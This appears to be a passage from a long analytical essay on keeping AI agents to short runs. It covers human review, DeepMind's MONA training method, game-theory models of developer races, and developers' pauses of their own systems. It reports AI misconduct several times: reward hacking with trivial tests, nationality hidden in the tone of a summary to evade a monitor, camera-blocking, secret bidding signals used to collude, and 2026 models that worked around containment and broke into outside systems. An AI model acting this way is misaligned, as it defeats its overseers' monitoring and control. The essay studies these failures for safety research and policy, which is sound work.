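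The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the opposing case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He is responding to the idea of "tool AI", which he traces to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool AI works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays routes but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern argues that such tools will lose to systems that act, partly because people want to reach their destination and directions are only a substitute. A person who approves each action also becomes the slowest part of the process, so replacing that person gains more as the AI improves. He adds that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, computing and outside sources learns more from the same resources. He allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to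 adopt them.

The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Drexler's services can take actions, as a missile guidance system does. A coding agent that edits files for ten minutes and then stops is an agent by Gwern's definition and a service by Drexler's. Gwern and Drexler disagree about whether people will keep making the larger decisions.

Gwern's premise about what users want has held up well. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online essay, AI laboratories are building agents because agents make business sense and users want them. Gwern's premise about slow human steps predicts the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released. His claim about learning has mixed support. Models that search for the tools they need do better than models given every tool description in advance, but language models acquired most of their general knowledge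 by predicting a fixed body of text. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Drexler's division between tactics and strategy fits current use of Claude Code, in which users make most of the decisions about what to do and the model makes most of those about how. He also expected specialised components, but one general model now translates, writes code and plans, and the "components" of a product are often copies of it with different instructions. This weakens a benefit he hoped for, that independently built systems would check one another.

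The premise about optimisation looks the weakest. OpenAI found that training purely on capability tasks made a model reason more about graders and monitors. Strong optimisation removes thoughts that don't raise the score, but thoughts about how the grader works can raise it.

### What a check-in buys

The commercial case for short runs depends on reliability. Suppose the billing job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

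$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Now suppose an engineer reviews every step and catches and fixes four errors in five. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success becomes

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

The price is 20 reviews. If the job would take a person $t$ hours and each review takes $r$ hours, the reviews pay for themselves when

$$0.46\,t > 20\,r.$$

For a two-day job of 16 working hours, a review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 22 minutes. At five minutes each, the engineer spends an hour and 40 minutes on reviews and gains more than seven hours of expected work. For a two-hour job the limit is under three minutes, which is barely enough time to read what changed.

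This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of reviews, because it assumes that an agent working alone never notices its own mistakes. A billing agent can compare the number of records in the old and new tables without anyone's help. Where software can do the checking, keeping runs short takes almost no human time. People are needed for judgments that tests can't make, such as whether the team would accept the new layout.

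Fewer, larger reviews are often a better trade-off. If the engineer checks the work only after every fifth step and still catches four in five faulty batches, the job succeeds 83% of the time with four reviews instead of 20. But larger batches are harder to check, and if the engineer catches only three in five faulty ones, the success rate falls to 68%. The right batch size is therefore about as much work as a reviewer can judge well.

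Reviews also take up a larger share of a job's time as agents get faster. Suppose each of the 20 steps takes the agent six minutes and each review takes five, so the job takes 220 minutes. A new model that works ten times as fast only cuts the total to 112 minutes, because the reviews still take 100. The job takes even longer if it has to wait for a reviewer, such as an engineer who is asleep. Gwern gives the extreme case of high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however good the software becomes.

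Reviewers also make mistakes. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the human players chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. In the example above, if the engineer also spoils one good step in a hundred, success with reviews drops from 82% to 67%, which is still much better than the 36% without them. But an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds at the whole job 98% of the time alone and only 81% of the time with this reviewer.

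Coding agents don't seem to be near that point on long tasks, since more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks needed someone to intervene. For now, check-ins are probably worthwhile on long jobs whose parts a person can judge in a few minutes. They are harder to justify on short jobs, on jobs where speed matters most, and wherever the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent was doing before judging its work.

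### Training one step at a time

Check-ins limit what an agent does between reviews, but they don't change what training taught it to aim for. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tried to change those aims. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action in the light of every reward that follows it in the episode. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and the episode has $T$ steps, training pushes the action at step $i$ towards a high value of

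$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

An early action that makes later rewards easier to get therefore becomes more likely, even if nobody would have approved of it. MONA counts only

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r_i^{A}$ is a judge's estimate of how much the step will help the rest of the job. The judge makes the estimate without seeing how the job turns out. The model can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the judge can see why they are useful.

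MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high score in a way the designer would not want. They compared it with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on the separate tests.

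In the second setting, loan decisions, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant as having a very low ratio of debt to income, and an English applicant with the same figures as having very little disposable income. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and its results stayed about the same when the researchers changed the nationality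 on an application.

The third setting was a small grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the DeepMind team released. Ordinary training produced the cheat 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA produced the cheat 0.0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

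The grid result used a perfect judge, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with a judge that had to learn from examples which actions lead to the intended behaviour and which lead to the cheat. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, a fractional loss of 88%. Heath attributes this to the short training (at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments), which seems right. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence that the learned judge prevents it, because an agent that seldom finishes the task has usually not learned enough to cheat.

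We therefore don't know how much performance a commercial system would lose if it were trained with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses nothing with an ideal judge, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the judge forecasts by imagining that expert finishing the job. But MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. As an example of what it gives up, they cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. A judge who can't see the point of such a move won't approve it, so the model is unlikely to learn it.

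In the test-writing experiment, the lower-scoring model produced better work, because the other model earned its extra reward by cheating. A lower score does mean worse work where the reward is accurate, as it is in Go and to a large extent in code with thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think more monitoring is enough for now, because these systems can do only limited harm. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers, so the developer has to keep each step small enough to judge. It removes the reward for cheating over several steps, but a model could still cheat that way because of something else it has learned.

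The two language-model experiments had only two steps each. It is not yet known how well the method works over hundreds of steps, as in a two-day database job.

### How long training episodes run in 2026

Developers say little about the length of their training episodes. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped to develop MONA, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that reinforcement learning was running over periods of a week at most, not a year. He expected models trained this way to learn to grab short-term reward rather than form the ambitious long-term goals that would make them seek power.

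The arithmetic from the first section partly supports him. If week-long episodes teach a model to care only about the coming week, and training goes on for months, the model gains nothing by pretending. But training on episodes of one length doesn't guarantee that a model cares about nothing beyond that length, as the experiment with the agents that gave points to their successors showed.

A week may also be longer than it sounds, because it's unclear from Shah's remark whether he meant a week of clock time or a task that would take a person a week. An agent that ran continuously for a week at five times human speed would do 840 hours of human work, or about five months at 40 hours a week. Some of that time would go to waiting for programs to finish, but the horizon would still not be short.

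OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the actions of long-running models may take place over hours, days or weeks. OpenAI was describing models at work, so this doesn't contradict Shah.

### Whether short runs add up to a long one

An obvious objection is that twenty short runs that pass a file along are really one long run. The agent that converts the sixth table reads what the previous agent wrote, and the chain as a whole carries out a plan that lasts all evening. A developer can't leave out the task notes, because agents need them to finish long jobs. Drexler's own design includes a shared library where systems store results for later systems to build on.

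A developer can reply that the file is a short text that a person or another model can read, and that the next run starts only if the reviewer approves. An agent working continuously never reaches a point where it has to fit everything that matters for the rest of the job on a page.

The loan experiment shows the limits of this reply, because it is a small chain of two runs in which the first writes a summary for the second and a monitor reads it. With ordinary training, the summary carried information that the monitor missed, although nobody had told the model to hide anything. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a developer who trains against a monitor should not reward the model for the result of the whole episode unless the developer can tolerate hidden messages. So the readable file protects a developer who rewards each run separately. If the developer instead scores the finished job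 and spreads the credit over all twenty runs, the training episode is as long as the job, however short each run is.

It is hard to reward each piece of a long job separately. The easiest way to score one piece is to let another agent finish the job and see whether the result works. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, made the final decision, and its success counted as approval for the summary. The cheating came back, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Under MONA, a developer can still run the tests for one piece, but can't use the success of the whole job as training feedback. For coding agents, that is probably the method's biggest drawback, since the final tests are easy to run and hard to replace with a judge's opinion.

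Long work may also require what some alignment researchers call stepping back, which means noticing that an approach is failing and choosing another with the larger goal in mind. An agent needs to do this often enough to get out of dead ends, but not so often that it finishes nothing. Short runs make stepping back harder. Suppose the agent on the sixth table discovers that the old system stores amounts in a form that the plan can't handle. Its instructions cover only that table, so it may build an awkward workaround even though the whole plan needs to change.

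The developer can let any run end early with a report that the plan is wrong, and have a separate run or the engineer revise the plan. Drexler's division of labour is similar, with machines handling tactics and people choosing the strategy. The drawback is that agents keep working on a failed plan until someone changes it, which wastes little work if reviews happen every few minutes but a lot if they happen once a day.

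Keeping this skill out of the individual runs may have a safety benefit. The same researchers worry that a model trained to check whether its current sub-goal still serves the larger one will eventually apply the same check to following instructions. The argument has several uncertain steps, and people are a partial counterexample because they easily abandon a failing method but seldom re-examine their priorities in life.

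The remaining doubt is about groups of agents. Drexler thought that collusion between AI systems would need peculiar and fragile conditions, but he conceded that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The DeepMind team tested something close to this but left it out of its main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including secret signals such as opening at 0.0001 when they could afford to bid high and at 0.01 when they couldn't. But they never settled into a stable arrangement, which the team attributed mostly to problems with its training set-up.

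That result is inconclusive, but the signals resemble the hidden messages in the loan summaries. A developer that splits a long job among many agents would be better off having a different model check the work, since a copy may respond to the same cues as the original. It would also have to reward each agent for its own piece, so here too it would give up the feedback from the finished job.

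## Why competition wears restrictions down, and when it does not

A developer that rewards its agents one piece at a time gives up what it could learn from the finished job, and a rival that doesn't bother may end up with the better agent. Most restrictions on memory and long runs have a similar problem. The argument that competition will wear them down goes like this:

- The restriction makes the product less useful to customers.
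- Customers can switch to another developer.
- Rivals won't adopt the restriction.
- Most of the safety benefit goes to people other than the developer.
- The developer therefore loses more than it gains, and drops the restriction.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how large the losses and benefits are, so it helps to try some numbers.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers sell similar agents, and each decides whether to withhold memory that lasts between sessions. An unrestricted agent occasionally causes an incident, such as leaking a customer's data, which costs its developer $c$ on average in lawsuits, repairs and lost business. For simplicity, we assume restricted agents cause none. The table gives one developer's profit in invented units.

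| | Rival restricts | Rival doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts | 98 | 90 |
| Developer doesn't restrict | $108 - c$ | $100 - c$ |

If both restrict, each loses 2 because customers get less and pay less. If only one restricts, it loses 10 and its rival gains 8.

When $c$ is 4 and its rival restricts, a developer earns 104 by not restricting and 98 by restricting. If the rival doesn't restrict, the developer earns 96 by not restricting and 90 by restricting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by not restricting, whatever its rival does, so both earn 96, although both would earn 98 if they both restricted.

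When $c$ exceeds 10, restricting is the better choice whatever the rival does, so competition no longer undermines the restriction. When $c$ is between 2 and 10, both developers would gain if both restricted, but neither would restrict alone.

Suppose a different restriction has a tenth of the effect on profits. A developer that restricts alone earns 99, its rival earns $100.8 - c$, and each earns 99.8 if both restrict. The threshold falls from 10 to 1, so a developer facing a $c$ of 4 would keep this restriction even if its rival never adopted it. But $c$ includes only losses from incidents that the restriction prevents, so a restriction that prevents almost none isn't worth keeping, even if it barely reduces profits.

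### How well the premises hold

The loss of usefulness varies most from one restriction to another. Customers would hardly notice if their agents knew nothing about the developer's monitoring, or if memories stayed within one customer's account, but they would notice a ban on user memory. Developers can also reduce the loss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends improving the performance of safer designs and measuring the remaining loss on realistic tasks. It gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes the model both more capable and easier to oversee.

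Customers who rent a model through an API can switch easily, as Leike noted. Switching is harder for someone whose assistant has stored years of personal history, so a developer that withholds user memory gives up a way of keeping customers. It is less clear how much a temporary disadvantage matters. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists advantages of arriving first, such as getting scarce data and staff before competitors do. But it also cites research suggesting that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from how the market responds. If so, a restriction that puts a developer a few months behind harms the developer less than the race metaphor suggests.

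The premise that others get the safety benefit holds best for the harms these restrictions mainly target. If the billing agent deletes a customer's records, the customer complains and the developer pays. But if an agent behaves well for a year and then helps other copies escape control, most of the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and her co-authors add that a company can't pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than that.

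If half the cost of each developer's incidents falls on its rival, because customers lose trust in agents generally, restricting alone saves a developer only $c/2$. The value of $c$ above which a developer gains from restricting alone therefore rises from 10 to 20, but both developers still gain from restricting together once $c$ exceeds 2.

The remaining premise, that rivals won't restrict their models, depends on what each developer expects the others to do. Most formal work on AI races addresses this question.

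### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model is equally bad for every team, with a payoff of 0.

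Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s - \Delta$. Letting the leader win gives it $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore stays behind only if

$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the chance is 80%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. Adding teams or enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

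Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy an AI worth $V$. Deployment costs $I$ and is safe with probability $\pi$. The follower gets a share $S$ of the value, and a failure costs each player $D$. The leader and the follower receive

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

A player deploys as soon as $L$ exceeds $F$. Both payoffs include the catastrophe term, so it cancels. Suppose $\pi$ is one half, $I$ is 10 and the winner takes everything. Each player then deploys once $V$ passes 20, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when $V$ exceeds 120 if $D$ is 100, or 1,020 if $D$ is 1,000. Tan calls the gap between the deployment threshold and this break-even threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as $D$ grows.

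The terms cancel only on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys anyway with the same risk. Tan defends this assumption by modelling a race already under way. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the risk would fall and the terms would no longer cancel.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that respond to each other in this way. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ below that maximum. When the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

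Fudenberg and Koh compare two outcomes, one in which firms race and one in which they keep pace with safety research. Which is stable depends on the rate of disaster, averaged in a particular way over the race. If that rate is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, only racing is stable. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, only keeping pace is stable. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With $\alpha$ at 2, $\beta$ at 1 and $g$ at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

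These cutoffs correspond to the 2 and the 10 in the game with two developers. The lower one is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down, and the higher one is what a firm gives up by slowing alone. Joint restraint can survive between the two cutoffs because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, which developers can't do in a game they play only once.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose what share of their computing to spend on capability research while AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing the best scientists in every field. In the model, a rule that binds all three lengthens this period from the 18 months it takes when they race to 69 months, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the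 industry gets much less of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the laboratories' eagerness to win so that racing would take that long. The results therefore illustrate the advantage of a common rule but don't measure it.

Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for commercial leadership and the rest to the laboratories' disregard for harm to each other, averaging over the two orders in which one can remove these causes. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share falls to 44%.

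These models describe how fast developers build AI, not whether a chat assistant remembers its users, so they apply best to restrictions on the agents that do a developer's own research.

### What can keep a restriction in place

Askell and her co-authors identify five things that make cooperation more attractive: trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a larger loss when nobody cooperates. Trust can't help in the original game, because when $c$ is 4, a developer earns 6 more by not restricting its model, whatever its rival does.

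But suppose some customers avoid a developer known to be the only unrestricted one, so that it earns $101 - c$ instead of $108 - c$. With $c$ at 4, restricting is now better if the rival restricts (98 against 97) and worse if the rival doesn't (90 against 96). A developer should restrict if it is at least 86% confident that its rival will. If restricting alone earns 95 instead of 90, 50% confidence is enough.

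The simplest way to protect a restriction from competition is to keep its cost low. An outsider can help by paying part of that cost, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that this can backfire. In its model, cheaper computing makes AI safer only if extra computing improves safety faster than it improves performance. Otherwise, developers use it to compete harder.

Liability raises $c$. In the original game, a law that added 7 to an unrestricted developer's expected costs would raise them from 4 to 11, making the restriction worth keeping even if no other developer kept it. Askell and her co-authors think such pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain by being first to market, don't compete by cutting safety. Tan proposes that developers post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes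 wrong. Stopping the race completely would take collateral of twice $D$, which no company could post if the risk were global ruin. For failures that people would survive, the amount is finite, and a deposit smaller than the full amount would still help.

Buyers who value safety can have the same effect, but only if they value it strongly. With $c$ at 4, they would have to add more than 6 to the payoff of a developer that is alone in restricting, and take more than 6 from one that is alone in refusing to. They also need to know what they are buying, and Askell and her co-authors compare AI to aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. A company might pay extra for an agent that can't wreck its database overnight, because the company would suffer the damage. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that agents somewhere will one day deceive their overseers.

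Agreements work when developers meet repeatedly and can tell who is cheating. Suppose both developers agree to restrict, and each will abandon the agreement for good once it catches the other breaking it. A cheat earns 104 instead of 98 until its rival finds out, and 96 instead of 98 from then on. If each values next quarter's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of this quarter's, and discovery takes $k$ quarters, cheating doesn't pay as long as

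$$\delta^k \ge \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9, the agreement survives if discovery takes two quarters ($\delta^2 = 0.81$) and fails if it takes three ($\delta^3 \approx 0.73$). If AI progresses so fast that next year's market will be very different from this year's, $\delta$ is lower and the agreement may fail even if discovery is prompt.

Industry self-regulation has had mixed success. Askell and her co-authors contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body, usually considered a success, with a weaker scheme in the chemical industry. The nuclear body may have done better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary measures work in the long term.

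### Who can see whether a developer is restricting

An agreement on product features is much easier to check than one on training. A rival can buy a subscription and find out in an afternoon whether an assistant keeps memories or an agent stops after an hour, but it can't easily find out which documents another developer removed from its training data or how long that developer's training episodes run.

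A developer can withhold oversight knowledge without any promise from its rivals, because doing so loses it very few sales. A limit to short training episodes is harder to keep, since it may reduce performance a lot and nobody outside the company can check whether the developer follows it.

In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But their teams choose a safety level only once, so a leader that learns how close its rival is can only cut safety to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that cheats, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm sees its rival's new model only after a delay, joint restraint survives any delay when risk is high, but only a short enough delay when risk is intermediate.

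Restrictions may fail first on models that a developer uses only internally, because the delay is longest for them. Rivals and customers can't see what these models are allowed to do. Long unsupervised work is also most valuable inside the company, because it helps to build the next model. A developer could cap its public product at an hour and let its own agents run for a week without losing customers.

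However, an agent that sabotages its developer's code or steals its models harms the developer first, so the developer bears much more of $c$ than it does for agents it sells. A well-informed developer might restrict its own agents more than its customers'. But sabotage by a capable agent would be hard to notice, and Askell and her co-authors warn that companies may underestimate the risks of their own systems. An agreement about internal use would therefore need inspectors inside the company, and it would also have to name the restrictions. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but sets no limit on development speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

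### Carlsmith's case for restraint, and the case against

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this subject in a personal capacity, supports "capability restraint", his term for slowing AI development when safety requires it. Safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. He thinks that people who accept that AI could destroy humanity unless developers slow down, but still reject slowing down, are in effect planning to die in those cases.

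He also thinks people are too quick to treat AI races as prisoner's dilemmas. In his example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world order is also somewhere between what the two countries want.

If the other country is going to rush, your country does better by rushing too. If the other country holds back, your best choice depends on how bad you think a world led by it would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world that your country leads is worth 1, a world that the other leads is worth $v$, and a compromise is worth the average of the last two. Rushing is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth $0.9 \times (1+v)/2$, so holding back is better when $v$ is above about 0.11. In that case, both countries rushing and both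 holding back can be stable, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and the countries may rush only because each expects the other to.

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that depends on other developers from restraint that one developer can manage alone. A developer with a lead can use some of it for safety work without falling behind, which he calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research. But the first option lasts only as long as the lead, and if a developer drops out, the risk from the others remains.

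He gives the case against restraint considerable weight:

- *It may not work.* Countries could cheat, and algorithms are harder to monitor than large data centres. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing would catch up in a little over two years.
- *It could concentrate power.* An international body strong enough to enforce a slowdown, or a single country that enforced it by military superiority, could abuse its position.
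- *It could help authoritarian countries.* Democracies might lose their lead by restricting only themselves, or by sharing technical secrets so that others could check their safety.
- *Delay has costs of its own.* People keep dying of causes that advanced AI might cure, and other threats to civilisation remain.

Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects reductions of that size to be achievable for at least several years, but not necessarily for decades. He is more hopeful about national regulation, which could hold all the companies in a country to the same standard, than about international agreements, but he is still fairly pessimistic about it. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change what each player stands to gain by deploying first.

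Most of these objections are weaker against withholding memory or oversight knowledge than against stopping AI development, because withholding them doesn't require a world authority and medical research can continue. But the fear of falling behind a foreign rival still applies in full to a cap on the agents that do a laboratory's own research. A developer that imposed such a cap alone would be using up its lead, and would need to know how many months it had lost.

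## What developers did when they restricted their own systems

Developers have restricted their own systems several times since 2023, and the head of one company has roughly estimated how much of its lead it lost by doing so. Most of the restrictions lasted days or weeks. Few targeted the capabilities that contribute to deception and that alignment researchers want to delay, but they are still the best evidence on whether a developer with rivals will continue to accept the setbacks of restraint.

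### Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft gave early users a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Within about a week users thought the chatbot was getting moody (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* mentions rude and off-topic replies in long conversations. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new topic with an empty context, so the cap limited the chatbot's memory as well as the length of the conversation.

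Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could confuse the model. It seems to have expected few complaints, because the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But four days later, in a post quoted by the investment site TipRanks, Microsoft acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back, and it raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day.

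Microsoft continued to raise the limits. According to Digital Trends (2023), it raised the daily limit to 100 turns on 24 February, then allowed 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day on 8 March. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports that the limits then rose to 15 and 150, and to 20 and 200 on 25 March. The conversation limit had quadrupled in 36 days.

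Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, credited the March increase to engineers' steady progress on quality. Users were also asking for longer chats, so it's hard to tell how much each reason mattered. Microsoft had promised from the first day to explore raising the cap. The cap targeted conversations that were going wrong and improved the product there, so it is weak evidence about whether a developer will sacrifice usefulness for safety. It does suggest that average usage data can hide a restriction's effect on users, since Microsoft's data suggested the cap would do little harm, yet complaints led the company to raise it within four days.

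### Memory

ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024. Anthropic added it to Claude in the autumn of 2025, starting with business customers. OpenAI may simply have built it sooner, so the gap of about a year and a half doesn't show that Anthropic held memory back on purpose.

The clearest delays came from legal requirements. OpenAI left Europe and South Korea out of the 2024 launch of ChatGPT's memory. When ChatGPT began to draw on past chats in April 2025, OpenAI excluded the European Union, Britain and several neighbouring countries, saying it needed outside reviews to comply with local rules there. It later extended the feature to them, so the rules delayed it more than they changed it.

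OpenAI also released the June 2026 version in stages. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that the company started with paying subscribers in the United States and planned to reach other countries and free users within weeks. Free users waited because serving them was expensive, so the delay wasn't a safety restriction.

Developers have mostly responded to worries about memory by letting users see and correct it. ChatGPT's users can correct its memory summary and, according to Gangwar, tell it which topics to bring up. Google added a similar Memory Summary to its assistant Gemini in November 2026, and the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports that users can also check when Gemini added or changed an item. These controls help a user who spots a stale fact about a holiday, but they help much less when an agent saves a harmful conclusion,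 because the user would have to recognise it as harmful.

In 2026 developers also released tools for importing memories from a rival assistant. These tools make it easier for customers with a long stored history to switch. But a developer that withholds user memory can't accept the imported history, so it would be at a disadvantage in attracting new customers as well as in keeping existing ones.

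### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI came closest to restricting long unsupervised work in 2026, when it gave some staff access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused that access. The company had already announced that the model disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI paused access because the model, to reach its assigned goal, sometimes worked around the restrictions meant to contain it, and the tests it had run before giving staff access had not caught this.

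OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the model's whole series of actions. The company's earlier controls checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

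One of the fixes improved the model's recall. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as runs grew longer, so it trained the new model to remember them, and the model then stayed within its instructions over longer runs. Better recall within a job made this kind of failure less likely, so a developer that took away an agent's notes to make long runs safer could make them more dangerous.

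To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test favoured the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them in response to incidents of the same kind. OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

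OpenAI did not publish how long the pause lasted or how much research was lost because of it. It said that the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and that it had since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. So staff were still spending time on false alarms after the pause ended.

This case also best fits the argument for delay, in which a restriction gives developers time to build better monitors and ends once the monitors work. OpenAI stopped the runs, built a monitor that could follow them, and allowed them again, without ever putting a permanent cap on run length.

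But the new safeguards were narrow. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models involved had been running in a security test without the usual guardrails.

### Training pauses and a shelved release

In August, after that incident, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic, which had found similar break-ins by its own models, also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

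In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, stopping all progress for 11 days would lose about 0.4 points. That estimate is probably too high, since other research could continue. But OpenAI used a great deal of computing on the repairs, which the index doesn't measure.

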